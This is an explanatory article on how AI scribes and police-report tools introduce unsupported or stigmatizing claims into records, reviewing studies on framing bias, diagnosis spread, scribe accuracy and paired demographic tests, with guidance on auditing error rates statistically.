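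For each decision, the model chose one of four treatment plans. The least responsive plan scored 0, the two intermediate plans scored 50 each, and the fullest plan scored 100. For the painful knee, carrying on as before scored 0, an MRI scan or a referral to a surgeon scored 50, and both together scored 100. The models also answered ten questions about their attitude to the patient, adapted from a questionnaire for clinicians.

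All nine models tended towards less treatment after stigmatizing notes, although some changed little for some conditions. Scores fell further with more insertions, and a single insertion was enough for a statistically significant change. However, each version had thousands of decisions, so even a small change would be statistically significant.

The wording had a far larger effect on both treatment and attitudes than the patient's name, age, gender or race. The researchers measured the effect on treatment with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, and the effect on attitudes by the share of variation explained. Doubt lowered treatment scores most, and blame worsened attitudes most. Treatment scores fell most for fibromyalgia, possibly because the models had no test result to counter the doubt.

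Huang and colleagues attribute these effects entirely to framing because the vital signs and laboratory results never changed, but other facts in the notes did. The neutral sickle cell note records that the man had difficulty getting to an appointment, whereas the stigmatizing one records only that he didn't show up. "Narcotic dependent" is close to a diagnosis, and nothing in the neutral note establishes it. So the experiment probably measures a mixture of tone, missing context and unsupported claims. That makes it weaker evidence about tone, but it is still relevant here because AI drafts can contain the same mixture.

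A higher score means fuller treatment, which isn't always better. A strong opioid dose, for example, can be the wrong choice. All nine models date from March 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may respond differently.

The researchers tried two remedies on the model that had done worst for each condition. Letting the model reason at length before answering reduced the bias but didn't remove it, and helped much less when the note contained many insertions. In the other remedy, self-debiasing, the model received definitions of doubt, blame and maligning, rewrote the note in neutral language and decided on treatment from its own rewrite. This worked less well than the longer reasoning. Neither remedy improved the attitude scores much.

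Huang and colleagues conclude that models struggle to recognise stigmatizing language even while it influences them. Another, simpler reason may be that the instructions rightly told the model not to add any information. It could change "no-showed" to "missed the appointment", but it couldn't restore an explanation that the note had left out. This is one reason to catch the problem in the first draft, while the recording still exists.

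### An unsupported possibility can spread

In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (November 2026), Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci tested what happens when one AI tool reads an unsupported diagnosis written by another. The study, led from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, used the records of 300 real hospital admissions from before language models wrote notes.

The researchers chose a diagnosis that appeared nowhere in a patient's record. A language model reworded one passage of the record, then made a second version of that passage that added the diagnosis as a possibility. Another model summarized the hospital stay from each version of the record. The researchers counted the cases in which the diagnosis appeared only in the summary of the version that mentioned it. This excluded cases in which the summarizing model would have produced the diagnosis anyway.

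The main reader, Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B, repeated 24.6% of the inserted diagnoses that often accompany the patient's main illness and 16.1% of those that rarely do. The difference was not statistically significant. Among five other readers, the rates ranged from 5.8% to 31.2% for the first group and from 2.5% to 23.9% for the second.

Nearly all the repeated diagnoses stayed hedged, and no reader turned more than 0.6% of the insertions into confirmed diagnoses. The readers' instructions were to use only the notes and to keep every "possible", so by that standard they performed correctly. The two readers with the most accurate summaries overall also repeated the most insertions, which suggests that buying a better model won't solve the problem. Standard quality scores for the summaries barely changed, so a hospital that monitored only those scores would probably miss it.

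A hedge gives less protection here than it seems to because of the US coding rule for hospital inpatients. The readers in this experiment were writing part of a discharge summary. If a doctor signed such a summary, a suspicion that no clinician had could be coded as a definite diagnosis, even if no model overstated anything.

The clinician among the three researchers checked 24 pairs of summaries without knowing which came from the altered record. He agreed with the automated count in 22 of them. But he considered only 14 of the 24 insertions unsupported, since most of the others were reasonable given the rest of the record. The reader had repeated seven of those 14, and he thought five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or change the patient's care. The researchers had deliberately picked equal numbers of repeated and unrepeated insertions, so the seven out of 14 doesn't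 show how often insertions are repeated. The five out of seven is more useful, though it rests on one doctor's view of seven cases.

If many of the insertions were reasonable, the headline rates partly measure the spread of plausible suggestions. The wording of an insertion also matters. When a different model wrote them, mostly in fewer words, the main reader repeated only 10.2% and 8.3%. The readers were all models with downloadable weights, and the experiment covered a single round of reading and writing, so it doesn't show whether a false possibility would disappear or come to be treated as fact after five rounds.

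### When the reader is a prosecutor

A police report can matter even more, because a prosecutor may decide a case without meeting the person. Harrington and Shaffer (2026), in *Learning About Police Bias*, studied what changed in North Carolina when body cameras gave prosecutors a second source of information. Police forces there adopted the cameras at different times between 2014 and 2019, mostly depending on when they could pay for them, so the researchers could compare counties that had just adopted cameras with counties that hadn't yet.

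After the cameras arrived, the rate at which courts imprisoned Black people fell by 10.5%. The rate for white people rose by 2.0%, which is small enough that it could be due to chance. The gap between the two groups shrank by about 14%. The drop in arrests explains little of this, since most of it was in arrests for minor offences that almost never lead to prison. Harrington and Shaffer estimate that about 84% of the fall for Black people came from decisions after arrest, such as charging, dismissal and sentencing.

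They also surveyed 203 prosecutors. On average, the prosecutors recalled that in 58% of their cases, after reading only the police report, they had felt certain about what the defendant had done. Before cameras arrived, prosecutors who more often felt certain had larger racial gaps in their results than colleagues with similar cases. Afterwards, the gaps fell for everyone, to about the level previously seen only among the most sceptical prosecutors. The survey took place in 2020, when many prosecutors had already worked with footage, so their answers may partly reflect what they had learned from it.

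One prosecutor described a report that cited a man's "furtive movements" as the reason for stopping him. The footage showed him just sitting there. "Furtive" attributes a motive, and a prosecutor with only the report would have had no reason to question it. Such problems would rarely come out at trial either, because more than 99% of the state's criminal cases end in a negotiated plea.

People wrote these reports, and the study didn't isolate the effect of any single sentence. Harrington and Shaffer point out that the cameras let prosecutors check a report, but may also have discouraged officers from writing biased ones. Either way, the results suggest that a claim in a police report is more dangerous when its reader has nothing to compare it with. An AI draft based on body-camera audio comes with footage, but that helps Daniel only if someone watches it before offering him a plea.

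### Some unwelcome labels protect people

A record has to contain unpleasant facts, as Somnath Saha, one of the researchers behind the Johns Hopkins study, points out in Undark's *The Invisible Effect Medical Notes Could Have on Care* (2023). If a patient isn't taking a drug, the next doctor needs to know. Otherwise the doctor may conclude that the dose is too low and prescribe too much.

This is a good reason to record that Daniel misses some tablets, but not to call him "non-compliant". "Takes the tablets most days" is a better warning for the next doctor because it gives some idea of how much he takes. If he also explained why he misses days, the doctor would know what to fix.

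The objection is stronger against careless attempts to clean up records. Xavier and colleagues tested two small language models as detectors of stigmatizing language on 3,643 clinical notes. The most accurate setting caught 94% of the stigmatizing notes but also flagged 53% of the others. Some of the false alarms were medically appropriate descriptions of serious illness. Searching for bad words has a similar weakness, because the same word can be harmless in another context, as in Sethi and colleagues' example of a "junky" cough. If software deleted everything such detectors flagged, it would remove information that patients need their doctors to have.

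A high severity rating is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't by itself justify deleting it. If Daniel had told his doctor that he drives after drinking, that would belong in the record even if he disliked it. The reviewer should also consider the harm of leaving a claim out. When the recording of an allergy answer is inaudible, writing either "allergic to aspirin" or "no known allergies" would be a dangerous guess. The safe entry is "Allergy answer inaudible, ask again", which can be resolved with one question.

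Some facts will make some readers think less of a person even in the plainest accurate wording. A documented opioid addiction may be one of them. The experiments show no way to remove this effect completely, but they are a reason to include facts in the person's favour, such as a treatment programme or a long period without relapse.

### A worked ranking

To turn all this into a ranking, start with the worst decision that could realistically follow from the claim:

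- **Low:** inconvenience.
- **Moderate:** an unnecessary test or appointment, or a delay that does no lasting damage.
- **High:** untreated pain or illness, unnecessary treatment, or the loss of a job or income.
- **Critical:** death, lasting injury or imprisonment.

The harm level then goes up by one if the reader has only the record to go on and the record subject is unlikely to see the entry first. It goes down by one if an independent check normally comes before the decision. It's better not to add up points for each factor, because a false allergy that one paramedic reads could then rank below a trivial mistake that fifty people read.

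The levels are judgments, and people who know what happens to the records later should help set them. The same words can rank differently in different files. "Lives with his sister" is harmless in a note about a sore throat, but in a hospital discharge plan it could lead staff to send Daniel home after an operation with nobody to look after him.

The table applies the rule to claims from Daniel's records and from the cases and experiments above, assuming each claim is wrong.

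| Unsupported claim | Worst realistic decision | Can anyone undo the result? | Will someone catch it first? | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Allergic to aspirin" | An emergency doctor withholds aspirin during a heart attack. | No | Unlikely; the patient may be too ill to speak. | Critical |
| "Daniel fled to avoid the police", with no footage | A prosecutor treats him as guilty of taking part in the fight, and he goes to prison. | No | Unlikely; it is his word against the report. | Critical |
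| The same sentence, with footage that prosecutors routinely watch | The same | No | Probably; the footage shows him walking. | High, down from critical |
| "Narcotic dependent", about a man with sickle cell disease | An emergency doctor gives him weaker pain relief. | No | Perhaps; he can object, but the label makes him less credible. | High |
| "Daniel is unreliable" | A manager dismisses him. | Sometimes, after a long dispute | Perhaps; his manager also knows his work. | High |
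| "Type 2 diabetes" | A doctor prescribes diabetes drugs. | Usually | Probably; a blood test normally comes first. | Moderate, down from high |
| "Non-compliant patient with depression" | A doctor blames a new symptom on depression and delays a test. | Usually | Perhaps; Daniel may read the note or speak up. | Moderate |
| "Possible pneumonia" | A hospital doctor orders an unnecessary X-ray. | Mostly | Perhaps; the doctor can examine the patient. | Moderate |
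| "Lives with his sister", in a note about a sore throat | A receptionist rings the wrong person. | Yes | It hardly matters. | Low |

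## Measuring how often a system writes unsupported claims

Anyone deciding whether to adopt, keep or withdraw an AI tool needs to know how often it writes unsupported claims. Published figures range from a fraction of a percent to most of the notes in a test, largely because researchers have counted different things.

### Claims, notes or people

Suppose that one in every 1,000 claims a tool writes is an unsupported attribution, and that each note contains 40 claims. If the errors fall at random, the share of notes with at least one is

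1 − 0.999^40 ≈ 3.9%

A patient with five notes has 200 claims on file, and the same calculation gives an 18% chance that at least one is an unsupported attribution. If only two of the 40 claims in a note are attributions, one attribution in 50 is unsupported. The tool's error rate is therefore 0.1% per claim, 2% per attribution, 4% per note or 18% per patient.

The rate per claim is the fairest for comparing two tools, because a longer note has more chances to go wrong. A clinic can use the rate per note to see how often staff will be asked to sign a note with an unsupported claim, and the rate per person comes closest to measuring harm. An auditor who labels each claim can work out the other rates later, but one who only marks whole notes as good or bad can't work out the rate per claim. Errors tend to cluster in difficult notes, so it's better to count the affected notes and people than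 to rely on the formula.

### Choosing the drafts and checking them

The auditor should randomly sample all the drafts the tool produced in a given period, including those that workers threw away. If workers pick the examples, they will probably pick memorable ones. The auditor should sample extra notes from consultations with several people present, since GPs report the most errors there, but must then weight those notes by their actual share of all drafts when calculating the overall rate.

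Unsupported claims have to be counted in the draft the software wrote, before anyone edited it. The digital-rights group EFF examined public records about Axon's police-report tool, Draft One, and found that it was often impossible to tell the AI's text from the officer's. A police force in that position can still run the tool again on old footage. *AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes a test of this kind that Australia's ABC News reported in October 2026. Draft One wrote that someone with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life, but according to the officer who reviewed the footage, the woman had said there were no threats.

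The auditor then listens to the recording instead of relying on the transcript, because a draft that repeats a misheard drug name will match the transcript. For each claim, the auditor notes the result of the support test (supported, overstated, contradicted or absent), whether the claim states a diagnosis, motive or trait, and how severe the harm would be if it were wrong.

Two people should do this independently. When errors are rare, the percentage of claims on which they agree is a poor check on their work. Suppose that each flags 10 of 1,000 claims, but only five are the same. They agree on 990 claims, or 99%, although they agree on only a third of the claims that either of them flagged. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

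κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who each flagged 1% of claims at random would agree on 98.02% of them. Observed agreement of 99% therefore gives a kappa of only (0.99 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802), or about 0.49.

The overlap also gives a rough idea of how many errors both reviewers missed. Suppose they discuss the 15 flagged claims and decide that all are real errors. The first reviewer found five of the second reviewer's 10, so the first reviewer probably finds about half of all errors. As the first reviewer found 10, there should be about 20 in total, including about five that neither noticed. The true number is probably higher, because both reviewers tend to miss errors that are hard to spot.

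### How many notes are enough

Suppose an auditor checks 300 notes and finds no unsupported attributions. A tool that makes them in 1% of its notes would still pass this audit about 5% of the time, since (1 − 0.01)^300 ≈ 0.05. The auditor can therefore rule out only rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. More generally, after n notes with no unsupported attributions, the 95% upper limit on the rate is roughly 3/n.

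To estimate a rate instead of only capping it, the auditor needs more notes. The usual formula for the sample size is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

where d is the margin of error and 1.96 comes from the 95% standard. For a rate of 1% and a margin of half a percentage point, n is about 1,520. The formula is only approximate when errors are this rare. If the auditor finds 15 affected notes in 1,500, a more accurate method (Wilson's) gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.6% to 1.6%. A confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of repeated audits.

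These numbers assume that each note is independent of the others. In practice, one doctor may mumble or work in a noisy room, and then many of that doctor's notes will contain errors. The auditor can allow for this by multiplying the sample size by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of notes per doctor and ρ measures how alike one doctor's notes are, from 0 for no more alike than anyone else's to 1 for identical. With 20 notes per doctor and a ρ of only 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, and the 1,520 notes become nearly 3,000. It helps to take a few notes from many doctors instead of many notes from a few.

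Comparisons need even larger samples. An auditor needs about 2,300 notes from each of two tools to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 1% rate and a 2% rate. Comparing how one tool treats two groups of people takes just as many notes per group.

A random audit is also a poor way to study the rarest and worst claims. If the 15 affected notes included a single critical claim, the interval for critical claims would run from almost zero to about 0.4%. Showing that a tool writes critical claims in fewer than one in 10,000 notes would take about 30,000 notes without one. It makes more sense to test the tool on recordings designed to provoke such claims, such as ones in which the answer about allergies is inaudible. This measures how the tool handles those situations, but not how often they occur in a real clinic.

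### What tests of AI scribes found

Nobody seems to have published an audit like this for attributions. The available tests are mostly small and use simulated consultations.

Before Ontario's list of approved AI scribes took effect in April 2025, the province's purchasing agency, Supply Ontario, gave every bidder the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals judged the resulting notes. According to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), nine of the 20 approved systems produced notes containing invented information. This included referrals for therapy or blood tests that nobody had mentioned, and a claim that the patient had anxiety, which the recordings never discussed. Twelve systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Seventeen missed key details about the patients' mental health in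 at least one of the two tests.

"Nine out of 20" is the share of systems that fabricated something, not the share of notes that contained a fabrication. If each system wrote one note per recording, between nine and 18 of the 40 notes contained a fabrication. That is still a lot, but it only describes how the systems handled two conversations, and testing more systems on the same two recordings would not show how they handle others.

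The real performance may have been worse. The vendors produced the notes offline and signed a statement that they hadn't edited them, but a vendor could still have run each recording several times and submitted the best result. Accuracy counted for only 4% of a vendor's score, compared with 30% for having a presence in Ontario, and a vendor could score zero for accuracy and still be approved.

Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, used more conversations and a stricter method. They played 14 simulated appointments to four commercial platforms and a free one, and compared each note with a list of key elements that two clinical experts had written for that case. On average, the notes omitted or garbled 26.3% of the elements. Omissions made up about 76% of the errors. Two clinicians rated an average of three errors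 per case as capable of causing moderate to severe harm. They agreed on 98.1% of the elements, but this figure counts ratings one point apart on a 0-to-4 scale as agreement.

Outright inventions were fairly rare in that test, but some were of the worst kind for the patient. They included made-up test results and made-up comments on the patient's memory and whether they took medication as prescribed.

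For *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) turned 11 real appointments into scripts. A researcher played the patient and a medical resident played the doctor, with one of two commercial AI scribes running. Two residents read each script with each product, which produced 44 draft notes. The residents found 127 errors across 31 of the notes (70%). If the notes were independent, the 95% interval for that percentage would be about 56% to 82%, but it should be wider because the 44 notes came from only 11 scripts. Two reviewers sorted the errors into types, but only the residents had looked for errors, so some probably went unnoticed.

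The number of errors a test finds can depend heavily on which conversations it uses. In the British study *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025) gave seven AI scribes recordings of eight acted consultations. The median number of errors was five for a consultation about a rash, where the diagnosis was uncertain, and zero for one about headaches, where the doctor gave a clear diagnosis and plan. Four of the scribes each suggested one diagnosis that the doctor had not proposed, typically benign prostatic hyperplasia, a non-cancerous enlargement of the prostate. All four suggestions came from the same consultation about prostate symptoms, so the study would have found none without that recording.

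None of these tests included notes written by people, who also make mistakes. A study in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in April 2026 compared AI and human notes. According to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), 11 AI tools and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of the same five primary care visits, and 30 raters scored them without knowing who or what had written them. The human notes scored higher in every case, including on accuracy.

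This is good evidence that the tools were worse at the task as a whole. However, the clinicians may have taken more care than they would at the end of a long day, and the quality scores don't measure unsupported claims alone. The raters used a version of the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument, which also gives points for qualities such as good organisation and usefulness. In Anderson and colleagues' test, notes averaged 36 out of 45 on a similar version, even though a quarter of the key elements were missing or wrong. An audit of attributions should apply the same support test to some human-written notes, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a 1% rate is an improvement.

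### Why the published rates differ so much

The four tests of scribes alone have headline figures that answer four different questions:

| Test | Headline figure | What it is a share of | Closest figure for unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor General of Ontario | 45% fabricated something | Systems | 9 to 18 of 40 notes |
| Anderson and colleagues | 26.3% missing or wrong | Key elements | Wrong content for 0.9–1.9% of key elements on the commercial platforms, 6.9% on the free one |
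| Biro and colleagues | 70% had an error | Notes | 10 additions across 44 notes |
| Draper and colleagues | 83.8% were omissions | Errors | 7.8% of errors were hallucinations |

Even the last column doesn't allow a fair comparison, because the definitions differ. Biro and colleagues count any "inappropriate or irrelevant" addition, which could include a true but useless detail. Draper and colleagues count anything without a basis in the audio, such as "no chest pain" when nobody had discussed it. Anderson and colleagues list what a note should contain, so their list is much better for finding gaps than for finding sentences that don't belong.

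The products also differed, and those in all four tests date from early 2025 or before. Current tools may do much better, but a buyer would need a new test to know. A buyer would also need a new test whenever a vendor changes the model behind a product, because the old rate was measured on the old version.

### Why omissions hide attributions

In a typical test, most errors are omissions, because a note leaves out most of what people say and a strict reviewer can find many details it should have kept. Attributions are few by comparison, so they barely affect the total number of errors.

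A total error count can hide a rise in hallucinations. In Draper and colleagues' test, about 84 of every 100 errors were omissions, eight were factual inaccuracies and eight were hallucinations, such as recording a non-smoker as a pipe smoker. If an update halved the omissions and doubled the hallucinations, the total would fall from 100 to about 66. The vendor could then report a third fewer errors, even though patients' records would contain twice as many invented diagnoses and habits.

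Hallucinations were also more severe on average. Four doctors rated each error from 1 (not relevant) to 5 (fatal), and 18.8% of hallucinations averaged 4 or more, compared with 5.3% of omissions. But omissions were so common that they made up 60% of these severe errors. An auditor can't ignore omissions, partly because a tool could get a perfect score for unsupported claims by writing almost nothing. Some omissions also damage a person's reputation, for example when a note leaves out Daniel's cancelled buses.

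Draper and colleagues combined severity and frequency in a single score. In one version, each error counts for its severity rating, so a fatal error counts as much as two and a half negligible ones. In the other, an error with severity w counts for e^w − e, so a fatal error counts as much as about 31 negligible ones. Nothing in the data shows which weighting is right, and a tool's ranking may depend on it. A table with the number of unsupported diagnoses, motives and traits at each severity level lets readers apply their own judgment.

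### Doctors' edits as indirect evidence

Listening to recordings is slow, and a health service may already have thousands of drafts that doctors have corrected. Zhou and colleagues compared 62,811 note sections and found that doctors' rewording made 5.5% of them less certain. As an estimate of how often drafts overstate certainty, this could be far too low, because it misses overconfident sentences that doctors overlooked, or far too high, because not every edit corrects an error. The most common swap between hedging words was a small change, from "likely" to "possibly".

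The main comparison also covered only reworded sentences, which software identified by their similarity to a sentence in the draft. If a doctor deleted "He has depression" and wrote a new sentence about poor sleep, the comparison included neither change. It therefore missed most of the doctors' changes, since they reworded 52,542 sentences but deleted 216,199 and added 165,939.

The edits also differed by specialty, with dermatologists shifting the wording furthest towards uncertainty and endocrinologists shifting it towards certainty. The difference may reflect the drafts, the illnesses or the habits of each specialty, and identifying the cause would require the recordings.

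Edits are more useful for deciding where to listen. Suppose that doctors soften 5% of sections. An auditor compares 200 softened sections and 200 others with the recordings, and finds overstated certainty in 30% of the first group and 2% of the second. The overall rate is

0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 2% = 3.4%

In this invented example, an auditor who looked only at the doctors' edits would have missed more than half of the overstated claims, because they are in sections that no doctor softened.

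### Why interviews give no rate

For social care, the best-known evidence comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British organisation that studies how AI affects society. The institute interviewed 39 social workers and managers in 17 local authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), a social-care advice organisation. Parker (2026), an associate director of the institute, reports in *Scribe and prejudice* that most of the social workers were enthusiastic about the tools, but that they had also caught serious errors, including "gibberish" in place of names and false reports of suicidal ideation.

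The false reports of suicidal thoughts show that this kind of error happens, and it is serious enough to justify a specific check. But dividing the number of such accounts by the 39 interviewees would not give an error rate, because they used the tools in very different ways and the total number of notes is unknown. They could also only describe errors that somebody had noticed. Some said they spent a few minutes checking the output and others said they spent hours, so the people who checked least may well have had the fewest errors to report.

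People's impressions of a tool can also be wrong. In RTI International's podcast episode *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), the criminologist Ian Adams describes a randomised trial of Draft One that found no time savings, although about half of the participating officers later told the researchers that the tool had saved them time. If people can misjudge how long they spent on their own reports, their impressions of how often the software writes unsupported claims deserve at least as much caution.

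Parker doesn't claim to have measured accuracy, and notes that councils have no detailed comparison of the tools' accuracy or bias. She also says the tools, used responsibly, may produce notes as good as or better than an overstretched social worker's. The interviews can't rule this out. To find out, a council could record a sample of visits with consent, have both the software and the social worker write them up, and apply the support test to both versions.

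### What senior officers thought of AI police reports

Adams and colleagues also tested the quality of AI-assisted police reports. They recruited 92 officers ranked sergeant or above, who had approved reports for an average of 21.8 years. The officers made 354 evaluations of 80 reports from a randomised trial, without knowing which ones involved AI. According to an article by the ACLU, a US civil liberties organisation, 20 of the 80 were Draft One reports.

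The officers rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy, by enough to move an average report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th. The two groups of reports showed no reliable difference on the combined quality score. The officers would have approved about 22% of the reports in either group, and they did no better than chance at guessing which reports involved AI.

The accuracy result has a p-value of 0.038, meaning that if the two kinds of report were equally accurate, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 4% of the time. This is fairly weak evidence because accuracy was one of six qualities compared, and a strict correction for six comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.008. The AI-assisted reports scored lower on all six, which the researchers present as further evidence, with a p-value of 0.031. But that p-value is valid only if the six ratings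 are independent, and an officer who dislikes a report will probably mark it down on several qualities at once.

The officers rated the AI-assisted reports lower for accuracy but approved them just as often. This makes it hard to accept the ACLU's view that the result shows experienced police managers can see through polished AI writing.

A bigger problem with using these ratings to estimate how often Draft One writes unsupported claims is that they measure perceived accuracy, as Adams himself puts it. A reader who had only the report would think "Daniel fled to avoid the police" was accurate, but might doubt a clumsy, truthful sentence.

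Another blind comparison had the opposite result. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025) is the developers' own evaluation of a different drafting system. Twenty-four experts compared 113 pairs of reports, in which one report of each pair was written with the system's help. The assisted reports scored higher on all six measures, but most of the gaps were small and only two were statistically significant. The largest gap was 4.05 against 3.75.

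The two experiments used different software and different experts, so both results may be right. Neither measured how many reports contain a motive or threat that the recording doesn't support. Police forces that draft reports from body-camera audio have most of what they need to measure this, provided they save the first draft along with the footage.

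## Testing whether some groups are misdescribed more often

An overall error rate can hide a large difference between groups. If four-fifths of suspects are white and the rest are Black, a tool that attributes an unsupported motive to 1% of all suspects could be doing so for 0.5% of the white suspects and 3% of the Black suspects.

### Racial differences in notes that people write

Doctors' own notes already differ by race, so an auditor needs to know how large that difference is before blaming AI for a gap. Sun, Oliwa and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Patient Descriptors*, searched 40,113 notes on 18,459 patients at a Chicago medical center for 15 descriptions such as "noncompliant", "agitated" and "refused". They used software to exclude irrelevant uses, such as a "non-compliant balloon". About 8% of patients had at least one negative description. The odds of having one were 2.54 times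 as high for Black patients as for white patients, after adjustment for age, insurance, illness and other differences. (The odds are the chance of having a negative description divided by the chance of not having one.) In a separate count, Black patients had 5.6 more negative notes per 100 patients than white patients.

Beach, Harrigian and colleagues (2025), in *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, looked for words that cast doubt on patients in 13 million notes from another US health system. Fewer than 1% of the notes contained any, such as "claims", "insists" or "poor historian" (someone who can't give a reliable account of their own illness). The adjusted odds of a note containing such words were 1.29 times as high for Black patients as for white patients. However, terms such as "drug-seeking" were less likely to appear in Black patients' notes than in other patients'.

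The gap was smaller in maternity care. Hulchafo, Scroggins and colleagues (2025), in *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes*, studied 18,646 patients at two hospitals and found stigmatizing language in the records of 54.9% of Black patients and 46.7% of white patients. The odds ratio was 1.39, falling to 1.22 after adjusting for demographics and to 1.16 after also adjusting for details of the birth. Black patients' records also contained more positive language, so part of the gap may reflect longer notes. The definition of stigmatizing language was broad enough to include "Complained of itching on palms/soles", and the researchers had to estimate race from names and neighbourhoods for 45% of patients.

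None of these studies compared the notes with what actually happened. A patient who "refused" a drug may have done so. Sun and colleagues also note that patients may miss treatment because of cost or distrust, and calling them "noncompliant" then blames them for it. The studies therefore show that some groups are described negatively more often, but not how many of those descriptions are unsupported.

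*Beyond Time Saved*, an article on evaluating AI documentation, asks whether AI scribes amplify, reduce or shift these existing patterns.

### The paired test

In a paired test, the auditor gives the software two versions of the same source material that differ only in one respect, such as the person's name, sex, race or dialect. A consistent difference between the drafts must therefore come from that change. In Daniel's account, for example, the auditor could change "Daniel" to "Danielle" and leave the missed appointments, the tablets and the sister unchanged.

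A language model can write a different draft each time, so the auditor generates several from each version. Reviewers then count the drafts that contain an unsupported attribution, preferably with names and pronouns hidden. For each source, let a be the share of such drafts from the first version and b the share from the second. With n sources, the paired difference is

D = [(a₁ − b₁) + (a₂ − b₂) + … + (aₙ − bₙ)] / n

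Here is an invented example with five transcripts and ten drafts of each version:

| Transcript | Drafts about a man with an unsupported attribution | Drafts about a woman with an unsupported attribution | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | +20 points |
| 2 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 | +30 points |
| 5 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 |

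The average difference is 10 percentage points, with more errors about men. Its 95% confidence interval is

D ± t × s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the five differences, about 14 points, and t is 2.78 for five pairs (it falls towards 1.96 in larger tests). The interval runs from about −8 to +28 points, so this test can't establish whether the software treats men worse. Generating more drafts from the same five transcripts would help only a little, because the five conversations may be unusual. It's better to add transcripts.

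Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out, leaving an average near zero. Some researchers therefore report a flip rate, the share of cases in which the model's decision changes when the auditor changes one detail. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an audit of emergency triage in which changing the patient's gender flipped between 9.9% and 43.8% of decisions, depending on the model. Some decisions would flip even if the auditor ran the same text twice, so a flip rate means little unless it is compared with the rate for identical text.

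Earlier work had found that the same model can show different biases in different languages, so *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) tested 15 pairs of emergency calls in both English and Mandarin. The calls in each pair differed only in a cue about religion, gender or race.

### Men's and women's needs in care summaries

In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) ran a paired test on 617 descriptions of older people's needs from real social-care records. Social workers in one London local authority wrote the descriptions, 361 about women and 256 about men. Meta's Llama 3 corrected the spelling and produced a copy of each text with the person's gender changed. Four models then summarised both versions at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries. Llama 3 and Google's Gemma were released in 2024, and BART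 and T5 in 2019.

Llama 3's summaries showed no significant gender difference on any measure, but Gemma's did. Gemma used more physical-health terms for men than for women (15,065 versus 14,391) and more mental-health terms (3,623 versus 3,351). It used "disabled" 19 times, 18 of them about men. It described several men as having a "complex medical history" but the matching women as having only a "medical history". In one pair, it wrote that the man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" and that the woman had "subsequent health complications".

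Councils allocate care according to need, so a vague summary could lead to a woman getting less help than a man with the same needs. Rickman didn't test whether care workers would make different decisions.

Rickman checked for invented illnesses by searching the summaries for any of 54 medical terms that didn't appear in the original texts. Across all four models there were only 18 inventions, or roughly one per 1,600 summaries, with 11 about women and seven about men. Gemma's gender gap therefore came mainly from leaving things out of women's summaries. A reviewer who applied only the support test could approve both summaries in a pair without noticing that the woman's needs looked smaller than the man's. A paired test should also count missing facts and vague wording.

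One summary by the older BART model ended by stating that a woman "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs", while the summary of the male version had no such sentence. BART used "unwise" 12 times about women and five times about men, a difference that could be due to chance. Rickman points out that a single sentence like this could still affect how a care professional treats that woman.

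Rickman also tested the measuring tools. One program for scoring how positive a text sounds gave different scores to the original male and female versions, although only the gender differed, so Rickman dropped it. An auditor who uses a language model to find unsupported claims should test that model the same way, or its bias could be mistaken for bias in the drafting tool.

The good result for Llama 3 is open to some doubt. Llama 3 had rewritten all the input texts, which may have made them easier for it to summarise. Rickman also had to remove records that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific conditions, because they would not be comparable once the person's gender was changed. Other researchers found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised Wikipedia text, so a council should test the model it plans to use on its own kind of records.

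### Axon's test of Draft One

Axon, which sells Draft One, has published a paired test of the product. *Examining Quality and Bias* (2024) describes 382 sample reports generated from transcripts in which Axon changed only the word for the suspect's race, using Asian, Black, Hispanic, white or a neutral control. Axon compared how complete the drafts were, how well they matched the transcript, and how many incriminating words they used, such as "fled" instead of "left". It found no statistically significant difference on any of the three measures.

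This is some evidence against a large effect of the race word, but Axon's post doesn't give the size of the differences or their margins of error. A rough calculation shows what a test of this size could miss. Suppose that changing the race word adds or removes an unsupported incriminating claim in 10% of pairs, about equally in each direction. The 95% margin of error is then

1.96 × √(0.10 / 382) ≈ 3.2 percentage points

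The test could easily miss a real gap of three percentage points, or 30 extra people in every 1,000. It is even weaker for rare errors. If the tool invented a threat in 1% of reports about white suspects and 2% of reports about Black suspects, the sample would contain about four and eight cases respectively, a difference that could well be due to chance.

To show that two groups get nearly equal treatment, an auditor should decide in advance how large a gap is acceptable and check that the whole confidence interval for the gap falls within that margin. Under the same assumption, a margin of one point would take about 3,800 pairs.

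Axon also examined 382 reports whose transcripts didn't mention race, using the race recorded on the police form, and again found no significant difference. That comparison could pick up the effects of location or an officer's choice of words, but the incidents differed, so it wasn't a paired test. Axon promised more detailed reports on both studies.

### When the software mishears some speakers more often

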